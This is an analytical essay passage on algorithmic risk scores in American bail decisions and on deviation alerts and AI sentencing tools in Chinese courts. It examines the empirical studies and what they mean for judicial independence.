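Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced its tool with the Public Safety Assessment, so the increase of 30% to 40% covers only the first two years. The new tool may account for part of the later decline. But the decline is also hard to explain with the blame theory, since a recommendation that protects judges from criticism should keep protecting them. Judges may have found the protection weaker than they hoped, or they may have paid less attention once the reform was no longer new, as seems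 to have happened in Virginia.

In an issue brief on reforms in two states, the American Constitution Society (2018) argued for aligning judges' incentives with the aims of reform. Penalties for ignoring a recommendation might make the recommendation's effect last, but they would threaten internal independence if court managers imposed them. Publishing each judge's override rate would be milder, though it could expose judges to public pressure instead.

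The evidence on race is mixed. The Intercept reported racial disparities in how Kentucky judges responded to the tool. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper on the reform, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for different trends across regions. Both findings can be correct, because Albright's concerns the type of bail and Stevenson's concerns who stayed in jail. A spoken reason such as "flight risk" would not help a reviewing court determine whether a judge had treated similar defendants differently.

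### Detention recommendations before an election

Kentucky's recommendations all favoured release. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied recommendations to detain high-risk defendants in a place where bail judges face competitive partisan elections. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow these recommendations just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little.

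Angelova and colleagues used difference-in-differences to track the pattern by quarter. A different mix of cases before elections could also have produced more detention, so they ran the same comparison on defendants' risk scores, the share of felony charges and the number of charges.

A high-risk defendant's chance of going home therefore depended partly on the date of the hearing. This is a problem of external independence even if no politician or voter contacts the judge, because the judge can anticipate the criticism. The judges probably had not changed their minds about the tool's value, since they returned to their old practice after the election. The small change in misconduct suggests that the additional detention did little to improve public safety.

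Elections are a poor way to review a bail decision, although they are a lawful form of accountability where judges stand for office, and voters are free to prefer a stricter judge. Voters may hear about a released defendant who committed a crime, but are unlikely to hear about one whom a judge detained unnecessarily. An appeal court can look at the judge's reasons in either case.

The election study does not show how much of the effect came from the recommendation. Judges may become stricter with high-risk defendants before an election whatever the tool recommends. Albright also cites *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a paper by the same three economists that is mainly about whether overrides are accurate. They found that judges made harsher decisions after police had arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of blame could explain this, and judges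 could feel that fear without a recommendation.

A recommendation to detain could still increase the pressure on a judge, because it leaves a record that a rival candidate can quote. A recommendation to release gives the judge something to cite when criticized, as low scores may have done for Virginia judges who sentenced sex offenders leniently. Whoever sets the threshold between the two recommendations therefore influences how exposed elected judges are to criticism, as well as how many people wait for trial in jail.

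## Are judges right when they overrule a bail score?

Kentucky's figures show that a recommendation can change bail decisions, but not whether the judges who rejected it were wrong. Two later studies tested this and seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the bail judges in one American city were less accurate in choosing whom to release than the score they could overrule. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers found that judges' decisions were no better when they saw a score, and that following the score automatically would have led to more needless bail.

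### What a detained defendant would have done

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can observe the mistake of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because that person was in jail. The judge's decision therefore determines which outcomes enter the data, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

One shortcut is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated reoffending in Virginia. The assumption fails if judges have private information. Suppose two men have the same score and the judge detains one of them because he has threatened a witness. The other man's good behaviour after release is poor evidence of what the detained man would have done.

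Researchers can use a better method in courts that assign cases almost at random. If defendants get whichever judge happens to be on duty, strict and lenient judges see similar mixes of people. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and 12%, 13% and 14% of the people they release miss court or are arrested again. A straight line through those points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, so about 15 in every 100 defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if everyone had been released.

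The most lenient judge in this example saw 12.6 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants (90 × 0.14). The 10 people that judge detained would therefore have added about 2.4 more if released, and the other seven or eight were in jail needlessly. The estimate becomes less reliable the further the line has to extend beyond the most lenient judge.

### An override study of 62 judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this method in a large mid-Atlantic city that had given its bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool produced two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

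Judges generally made their decision from a written report before the hearing, then announced it by video link in less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and facts that the scores left out. In one redacted example, the tool recommended that a homeless defendant accused of endangering the welfare of children be released on condition of reporting in person. A pretrial officer disagreed, citing signs of mental illness, the defendant's existing pretrial release for similar charges, and a threat to a victim, a witness or the community. A judge who detained this defendant would be acting mainly on private information.

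Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They did pay attention to the tool, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched to detention.

Counting how often events proved the judge right would mix disagreements about risk with disagreements about the threshold. To remove differences of threshold, the economists compared each judge with a version of the score that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

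difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share of people with the lowest scores

The difference is zero for a judge who only prefers another threshold. A positive difference means that the judge's choices of whom to release were less accurate than choices based on the score would have been. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average misconduct rate. It was positive for an estimated 90% of judges and negative for the other 10%. The published abstract of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also gives both shares.

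The 90% figure holds up fairly well. Its standard error is about 6 points, and it was 91% when the economists weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The weighted result makes it unlikely that judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent more violent crime. The 90% figure depends on the near-random assignment of cases. If the economists had only assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the score could have been anything from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst assumptions for the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

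The economists also estimate, with much less certainty, that 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The economists also estimated that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% of released defendants to 14.7%. The number of incidents would still have risen, from roughly 13 per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because judges had released only 83% of them. But if the estimate is right, the defendants whom judges jailed were on average less risky than those they released. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so the two groups may have been equally risky. That would still be a poor result, because the judges' task was to detain the riskier defendants.

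### What the better judges noticed

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used facts outside the score. To test this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang modeled each group's decisions using only the recorded facts. Each model captured the judges' usual habits but not their private information or day-to-day inconsistency. The better judges decided more accurately than their model, so whatever they added to their usual habits was useful. The weaker judges were less accurate than their model and would have done better by applying their usual habits consistently.

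The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors in the pretrial report. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to order drug treatment or counselling. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that in a survey the weaker judges attached more importance than the better judges to demographic factors, including race, and less to substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants who posed the same risk.

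It was the weaker judges who made harsher decisions after an unrelated violent case, as mentioned earlier. The NBER paper shows that their release rate was about 12 percentage points lower two work periods after such a case, with no similar fall among the better judges. A written reason might not expose this mistake, because the judge may be unaware of it.

The comparison between the groups is only suggestive. The economists placed judges in the better group if the probability that they did worse than the score was below 90%, so the group probably includes some who did worse. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict a judge's group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the standard error was nearly 12 points and the economists tested many characteristics, so the difference could be due to chance.

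Judges' skill seemed to persist, since their results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably tell the good judges from the rest, so a court that wanted to restrict only its weaker judges would sometimes pick the wrong ones.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how the Wisconsin researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges would see a score. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the criminal history used to calculate them and an overall recommendation. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and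 a defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. The assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. They looked at whether the judge required cash bail or accepted a signature bond, which needs no deposit. They describe the data as interim and the analysis as an illustration of their method. Their main results pool all the decisions and do not compare judges.

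Random assignment gets around the missing outcomes, at least for comparing decisions with and without the score. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 750 of them would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but it should be about the same in both groups. If judges without the printout give signature bonds to 580 of these people and judges with it give them to 600, needless cash bail has fallen by 20 cases, whatever the true total is. In general:

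change in needless cash bail = people released without misconduct when judges lack the score − people released without misconduct when judges have it

In this example, that is 580 − 600 = −20.

Judges' decisions matched the PSA recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the score, but this matches the rate for those who did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in needless cash bail, in wrongful releases or in the two combined. This held for missed court dates, new offences and new violent offences.

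No defendant in the trial had bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range was narrow enough to show that always following the score's recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges imposed. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without the printout required it in 25%. For new violent offences, the score's overall error rate was also clearly higher than the judges'. Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers asked it to decide from the same facts.

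Which system is better depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with wrongful release. For new violent offences, the data favoured the judges if needless bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongful release. For missed court dates, it had to be considered at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those ratios the evidence was inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better.

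### How both results can be true

The most important difference between the studies is how they set the threshold. The economists moved the score's threshold until it released as many people as each judge did. The Dane County researchers tested the recommendation at its built-in threshold. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if its threshold is badly placed.

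Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released. A judge requires cash bail from 25 people, 7 of whom would have offended. A judge who followed the score would require it from 36 people, 11 of whom would have offended. If that judge used the score to choose only 25 people, 9 of them would have offended.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Needless bail | Wrongful releases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
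| Judge | 25 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Score, at its own threshold | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Score, at the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The Dane County researchers would report that the judge does better, with 31 errors to the score's 34. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang would report that the score does better, with 27 errors to the judge's 31. These figures are invented and show only that the two findings can both be true. Nobody has shown that the PSA would have made fewer errors than Dane County's judges if it had released the same share of defendants.

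The trial also measured the effect of giving judges a score, whereas every judge in the city already had one. Its null result is about what one would expect if most judges resembled those in the city, because even an accurate score does little good if judges override it in the wrong cases. The result would also make sense if the score told judges little they didn't already know. The agreement rate barely changed, which left little room for accuracy to change in either direction.

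The Dane County judges may also have had better private information than the city's judges, because they heard from defence lawyers at live hearings, while the city's judges mostly decided from paperwork. A measured effect partly depends on how readily the judges in a trial respond to advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to recommendations in different ways.

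One weakness of the trial is that the same judges worked with and without the printout. If it taught them which facts to look for, and they then looked for those facts in cases without it, the comparison would understate the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this did not happen, and they used only first arrests to make that assumption more plausible.

A sister trial in four Utah counties shows how much the local setting matters. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares cases in which judges received the PSA with cases in which they did not, 9,855 in all. Judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal records they chose to look up. They were far stricter than the recommendation, the opposite of the pattern in Wisconsin.

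| Share of all cases | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

The printout raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. The PSA scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning them into a recommendation. So overruling the PSA mostly meant leniency in Dane County and cash bail in Utah.

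### The case for limiting overrides

Before either of these studies, economists had argued that algorithms could improve on bail judges. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. They estimated that following the model could reduce either crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%, while also narrowing racial disparities. Judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained additional people from every level of risk, not just the highest.

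Rambachan (2024) used the same data but made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with a model's where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing all their decisions was also better depended on how one valued the outcomes. His 20% is a minimum for one kind of mistake, so it does not conflict with the 90% in the later study.

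Together with the override study, this work supports a serious argument for restricting judges' freedom to depart from a score, on the view that judicial independence does not entitle them to make avoidable errors. Someone detained needlessly can lose a job or a home, and a wrongful release can leave someone else injured. If most judges sort defendants less accurately than a simple formula, their discretion adds to both kinds of harm without serving any purpose that the law recognises. It also makes a defendant's liberty depend on which judge is on duty. Judges may not improve with experience, because a judge who detains someone needlessly never sees proof of the mistake.

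The usual objection is that courts have aims besides accurate prediction. This objection is strong at sentencing, where Virginia's judges could treat a young defendant as less to blame, but weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, the law let judges consider only facts relevant to a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. It expressly barred them from detaining someone for refusing to admit guilt. The judges in Kleinberg's data worked under a similar limit. A judge in such a system who detains someone because the crime was shocking, and not because of any risk, is pursuing an aim the legislature has ruled out.

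This reply defeats the broad form of the objection but leaves several problems. A law that limits judges to considering flight and rearrest must still set the level of risk that justifies detention, a question the override study deliberately leaves out. Making the PSA's recommendations binding would have made cash bail more common in Dane County and much rarer in Utah, and neither change would have followed from the score's accuracy.

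Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. Police do not find every offence, and they look harder in some neighbourhoods than in others. A judge who discounts a score for that reason may be right about the defendant but look inaccurate in the rearrest data.

There is a further gap between predicting misconduct and preventing it. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types according to what would happen under each decision:

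| Type | If released | If the judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens after release, so it cannot separate the "preventable" from the "hopeless". A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because bail would make no difference may fully accept the prediction. Imai and colleagues propose that tools should estimate what would happen under release and under bail, though they have not built one that does. When they applied the idea to Utah, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the values they assigned to bail, rearrest and regret over unnecessary detention. Decisions made with the score were more lenient, so they rated better more often when cash bail was assumed to be more harmful.

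A ban on overrides would also stop the judges whose overrides improve on the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang do not recommend a ban. They suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts outside the score, and leave open how to constrain those who do not improve. Nobody can yet identify the weaker judges with confidence, so a court president who withdrew discretion from some judges would be interfering with internal independence on doubtful evidence.

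A limit set by statute and applied to all judges would be more defensible. The legislature could let judges choose a threshold within a range but require them to cite a specific fact, such as a threat to a witness, before treating a defendant as riskier than the score indicates. This would rule out overrides based only on a bad feeling after yesterday's violent case. The rule would need testing, since weak judges might learn to cite a permitted fact for the same decisions. Giving each judge confidential feedback on how the defendants they released had behaved would be less intrusive and could help judges willing to learn from it.

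### Whether judges defer to scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in their review that judges often override scores. They also conclude that the available evidence does not suggest automation bias, the over-reliance on algorithms that critics of court algorithms often fear. They point out that the influence of Virginia's score declined over time, when growing dependence would have increased it. In one laboratory experiment they describe, participants who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

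That is reasonable evidence that judges do not simply rubber-stamp a score. But the review was not systematic, and most of the good studies cover a handful of tools in American courts. It calls for research that follows judges for longer. The review also leaves out software that drafts documents or searches for legal sources, so its conclusion does not extend to a judge working from a chatbot's draft.

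Override rates are also a poor test of automation bias. The city's judges followed 82% of recommendations, but the data do not show how many of those they had thought about. A judge may reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next. Releases fell by nearly 14 points at the threshold where the city's recommendation changed, which suggests that the recommendation had some influence on judges, although defendants on either side of the threshold also differed somewhat in risk.

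A better test would use cases where the score was wrong and the judge could have noticed. The sentencing study cited earlier, in which officials' arithmetic errors influenced sentences, comes close. It suggests that courts can follow a mistaken recommendation even if they often reject sound ones. Bail courts could run this test on their own records by finding scores that staff later corrected and counting how often the judge followed the wrong score even though the correct criminal history was in the file.

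## China: alerts when a draft judgment departs from similar cases

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's draft judgment with similar earlier cases and sends a warning when they differ too much. The judge may then have to explain the difference to a superior before issuing the judgment. American bail judges, by contrast, could reject a score with little or no explanation, and usually nobody in the courthouse asked them to defend the choice.

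### Why the courts wanted alerts

Chinese judges long needed a superior's approval before they could issue a judgment. The Supreme People's Court recognised that this left them open to improper interference. In reforms from 2014 to 2017, it abolished the approvals and adopted the principle that whoever hears a case decides it and is liable for the decision. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, by the two founders of a website on Chinese law, reports that some courts that dropped approvals early then found their judges applying different standards to similar cases.

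The Supreme People's Court abolished an earlier system for supervising judges because it invited interference, and adopted "similar judgments for similar cases" as another way to supervise them. If a ruling conflicts with an earlier one from the same court or a higher court, the court president and the head of the judge's division are supposed to step in. China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System* gives the aims as unifying the application of law and restricting judges' discretion. The alerts therefore serve part of the abolished system's purpose.

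Heavy caseloads were the other reason courts turned to software. In informal conversations reported in The Diplomat, judges said they most wanted a program that would write judgments for them. They were less impressed by the similar cases the system found, which often did not resemble their own closely enough to help. Experienced judges saw no need for the system, though newer ones were willing to learn from it. The conversations took place before today's language models existed.

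*Smart courts, smart justice?*, a dissertation on Chinese courts from 2013 to 2022, traces the reforms to a belief that automation would turn the administration of justice into a real science. Someone who believes this will tend to see two different sentences for similar facts as an error to correct.

### The compulsory search

National guidance from July 2020 tells judges when to look for similar cases. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), they must do so when:

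- someone proposes sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee
- the relevant legal principles are unclear or not yet settled
- a court president or division head orders a search under their supervisory powers
- "other relevant circumstances" call for it

The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor concludes in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) that judges need to search for similar cases only where the law is unclear. The third and fourth grounds go further, since a court president can order a search even when the law is clear. Provinces can also add their own rules. The law firm Han Kun notes that Jiangsu's high court had made search reports mandatory two weeks earlier.

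The judge first searches the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases", then its other model cases and judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next higher court and the judge's own court. The judge can stop searching once one level produces a match. Only guiding cases have real authority. Judges should "refer to" them unless a later law or judicial interpretation conflicts with them, whereas other cases are only for judges to consider. A judge who departs from an ordinary similar case therefore does not formally break any rule.

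The judge is responsible for the accuracy of the search and must record the database, the method and how the results influenced the case. This record goes into the case file, often as part of a trial report that the parties and their lawyers cannot see. If a party submits a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. For any other case, the judge may reply in the judgment or orally. Supreme People's Court Monitor expected judges to prefer replying orally because it is less risky for them.

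### Who defines "similar"

The 2020 guidance defines similar cases as final judgments that resemble the pending case in their basic facts, points in dispute or legal issues, but it does not specify how close the resemblance must be. A judge who searches by keyword decides this personally. When software selects the cases, the threshold depends on which facts it records and how much weight it gives to each.

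The legal scholar Luo writes in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that internal court authorities often define in practice which cases count as similar. People outside the courts may also take part. Shanghai's high court developed its "206" system for criminal cases with the technology company iFlyTek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to build into it, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). Prosecutors and police therefore helped shape a tool that advises judges on the cases they bring, which is a problem for external independence.

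Outsiders have little chance of checking the comparison. The number of judgments Chinese courts published online fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023, then rose to nearly 11 million in 2025, according to the business news outlet Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Only court staff can search a separate national database, which was planned to open in January 2024. A defence lawyer who suspects that the software has chosen unusually harsh cases may be unable to find the milder ones.

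### From comparison to alert

Jiangsu's high court has the best-described alert system. Its platform recommends similar cases and legal sources, helps with sentencing and corrects errors. It also reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates a "deviance ratio" between the prediction and the judge's sentence. It issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

The Oxford Institute does not give the formula, but a natural one would be:

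deviance ratio = difference between the judge's sentence and the predicted one ÷ predicted sentence

Suppose the threshold is 25%. If the software predicts a sentence of six months and the judge drafts one of four months, the two-month difference is 33% of the prediction and triggers an alert. If the software predicts ten years and the judge drafts eight, the two-year difference is 20% of the prediction and does not trigger an alert.

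This kind of ratio also doesn't account for how much earlier sentences varied. If judges gave comparable defendants 12 to 36 months, with an average of 24, a draft of 14 months deviates from the average by 42%, even though other judges have given shorter sentences. An alert based on the spread of past sentences would not be triggered by that draft.

Even a well-designed alert shows only how much the judge and the software disagree, not why. The judge may have information the software lacks, may have misread the statute, or may have taken a bribe, or the software may have matched the wrong cases. Someone has to ask the judge for the reason, and it matters a great deal who asks.

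### A press report and the court's own rules

The best-known account of the system is Chen's 2022 South China Morning Post article, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, which reported that AI had a role in every verdict. Chen's source was an article by Xu Jianfeng, the director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, and his colleagues. They wrote that the system connected to the desk of every working judge and had cut the average workload by more than a third. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that judges had to consult the AI before sentencing and explain in writing if they rejected its advice.

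Later reports that repeat this claim add no evidence. Xu's team also had an interest in making the system sound powerful and complete, since his centre works for the court that promoted it. The 2020 guidance required a search only in certain cases, and judges had to respond in the judgment only to guiding cases that a party had submitted. Some courts may well have demanded more, but a duty on every judge in China would go far beyond those rules.

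On 8 December 2022 the court issued a text that points the other way, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 5 of the English version sets out four principles:

- Replacement: "AI shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances.
- Assistance: results are "for supplemental references only, for adjudication or judicial supervision and management".
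- Freedom to decline: all users have the right "to decide whether or not to use judicial AI assistance" and to stop using it.
- Responsibility: "all judicial accountability ultimately falls on the decision-maker".

The Supreme People's Court's Chinese text is a little clearer on two of these. It allows users to withdraw at any time, and its word for the decision-maker means the person who adjudicates, not a manager or supplier.

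A judge who may decline to use the tool can hardly have a duty to consult it. But the Opinions came after the press report and may have changed the practice, so they do not prove the report wrong. They are also not an enforceable regulation. The Oxford Institute describes them as a policy guideline that does not address what happens when a court fails to comply.

The Opinions also allow alerts. Article 8 lists similar-case recommendations as help with deciding cases, while Article 10 lists deviation alerts under court management, next to the prevention of corruption. A judge can close a window of recommended cases, but the judge's right to decline assistance may not stop an alert that goes to the division head, because the division head is then the user. Article 5 itself allows the results to serve as a reference for supervision, and the Opinions do not prevent a superior from demanding an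 explanation.

### Explaining a departure to court leadership

Luo's fieldwork suggests that when a system flags a draft, judges must justify the departure to court leadership before they can proceed. The systems he describes flag drafts that diverge from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some automatically propose a correction. One provincial high court told him that courts were moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges in a Jiangsu court called a drafting platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room for their own views.

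This is better evidence than the press report because it comes from a researcher who studied the courts directly. However, Luo's summary does not give the number of courts or judges, the share of drafts that trigger an alert, or how often a judge then changes the sentence. He concludes that alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning. That is plausible from his account, but it could be true of only a few strict courts.

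The evidence for each step of the process therefore differs in strength:

| Step | Main evidence | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Search for similar cases | National guidance of 2020 | Certain cases nationwide, with further rules in some provinces |
| Comparison and alert | Description of Jiangsu's platform | Individual courts; the 2022 Opinions encourage alerts but do not require them |
| Explanation to leadership | Luo's fieldwork | Unknown number of courts |
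| Review by a superior | Supreme People's Court policy, as The Diplomat describes it | Rulings that conflict with earlier ones from the same or a higher court |

### Sentencing recommendations in Shanghai

The most precise figures on AI in Chinese sentencing concern its use by prosecutors. In Shanghai, the 206 system weighs more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the offence, and suggests a sentence. Prosecutors may show the suggested sentence to a suspect when negotiating a guilty plea. *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, by Wu and Lin, used data from the city's prosecution service and found that judges accepted 75.8% of recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. The AI-supported cases also took 23% less time.

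The difference of 10.2 percentage points may not be an effect of the software. Wu and Lin's summary mentions no adjustment for the type of case, and prosecutors may use the system more in simple cases. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If simple cases make up 86% of the AI-supported group and 52% of the other, the acceptance rates are:

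with AI: 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 50% = 75.8%

without AI: 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 50% = 65.6%

These shares are invented, but they reproduce the published figures exactly even if the software has no effect. The shorter processing time could have the same cause.

A real effect would still be hard to interpret. The 206 system gives its recommendations to both judges and prosecutors, so a judge who agrees with a prosecutor may only be following the same recommendation. Their agreement also doesn't show that the sentence was right. These figures don't measure what happens when a judge receives a deviation alert.

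In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin observed an anchoring effect among prosecutors, who found it very hard to depart from the predicted number once they had seen it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. If judges react in the same way, an alert could change a sentence before any superior gets involved. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it, whereas Eric Loomis could see his scores.

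### Sole responsibility and the cost of departing

Formally, the judge is fully responsible for a sentence, whatever the software recommended. According to Yicai, Supreme People's Court policy makes judges responsible for life for the quality of their decisions. Disciplinary committees can examine whether a judge deliberately broke the law or caused serious harm through gross negligence. Every court also has a committee that evaluates its judges' performance.

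This ought to encourage independent thought, since a judge who will answer for a mistake has good reason to reject bad advice. An alert weakens that incentive, because a judge who departs from the prediction must write a justification, wait for a superior to read it and perhaps fail to persuade them. If the sentence later proves wrong, the file may show that the judge ignored a warning, whereas a judge who followed the prediction can point to the similar cases.

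Albright thought that in Kentucky, a recommendation to release a defendant protected judges from blame for being lenient. A deviation alert protects judges who give the usual sentence, and makes it riskier to be either more lenient or more severe. The alert is also seen by someone with power over the judge's career. Judges will probably depart from the prediction when they feel strongly about a case and follow it when they have only moderate doubts. Those doubts may be right in many cases.

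Wu and Lin add that the system lets the judge, the prosecutor and the developer blame one another or the algorithm when a sentence goes wrong. The Supreme People's Court's principle that the judge is always responsible rules out this excuse in law, but it also means that a superior who talks a judge out of a sound sentence may escape blame.

A court could measure how strongly alerts influence its judges by having the software check every draft but send alerts for only a random half, much as Dane County did with its printouts. Comparing the final sentences in the two groups would show how far alerts move judges towards the prediction, and comparing reversals on appeal would give some idea of whether the changes were improvements.

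### Equal treatment, corruption and internal independence

The argument for alerts starts with the injustice that a sentence can depend on which judge hears the case, as bail rulings seemed to in Harris County. A defendant who draws a strict judge cannot tell that this has happened. An alert can show a judge how colleagues have decided similar cases, which a judge working alone may not know. Judges who have made a simple error, such as overlooking a sentencing rule, will be glad of the warning.

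Alerts are better at making sentences consistent than at making them fair. Suppose courts usually give 24 months for an offence that deserves 18, and each alert moves a judge halfway towards the usual sentence. A judge who had correctly drafted 18 months now gives 21. As such sentences enter the database, the range of sentences narrows but the average barely changes, and the next judge who drafts 18 months looks even more unusual. Wu and Lin warn that software trained on past cases can entrench old injustices in this way.

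Corruption gives courts a further reason to look at unusual sentences, because an unexplained light sentence may be a sign that the judge took a bribe. But most unusual sentences will not involve bribery. Suppose 20 of 10,000 sentences involve a bribe, and alerts flag 15 of those along with 5% of the rest. Only 15 of about 514 alerts, or 3%, would then involve a bribe. In this invented example, an alert would justify a confidential check, but not a presumption that the judge has done something wrong. A corrupt judge who knows the threshold can also avoid an alert by staying just below it.

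Under the Council of Europe's standards, which do not bind China, an alert that only the judge sees could count as a permissible guide. A duty to satisfy court leadership before issuing a judgment would threaten internal independence, because someone who did not hear the case could delay or change the decision. It would also be hard to reconcile with China's own principle that whoever hears a case decides it. The old approvals had the same defect, and a corrupt superior could use an alert as a pretext as easily as an approval.

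Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that common law courts understand transparency as letting the parties contest a decision, while Chinese courts understand it as making judges' work visible to supervisors. On the common law view, the explanation for an unusual sentence belongs in the judgment, where the defendant and an appeal court can read it, but on the Chinese view it can go to the division head in a confidential file.

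Courts could keep most of the benefits with less danger to the judge. The software would alert only the judge, who would then either correct the draft or explain in the judgment why it differs from similar cases. Inspectors with no power over pending cases could look for suspicious patterns after the judgments were final. The drawback is that a corrupt sentence would stand until an appeal or inspection caught it, whereas a superior who reads every alert might stop it before it was issued.

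### The position in 2026

Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature on 9 March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role in trials and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. His statement repeats the 2022 principle and leaves open how a judge must answer to a superior after an alert.

Some Chinese courts now use software to draft judgments as well as compare them. Since June 2024, courts in Shenzhen have used a language model that summarises the facts, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the reasoning of judgments. By September 2026, courts had used it in more than 600,000 cases, and the Supreme People's Court had built its functions into the national case-handling platform for pilot use in 23 courts in 11 provinces, according to Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

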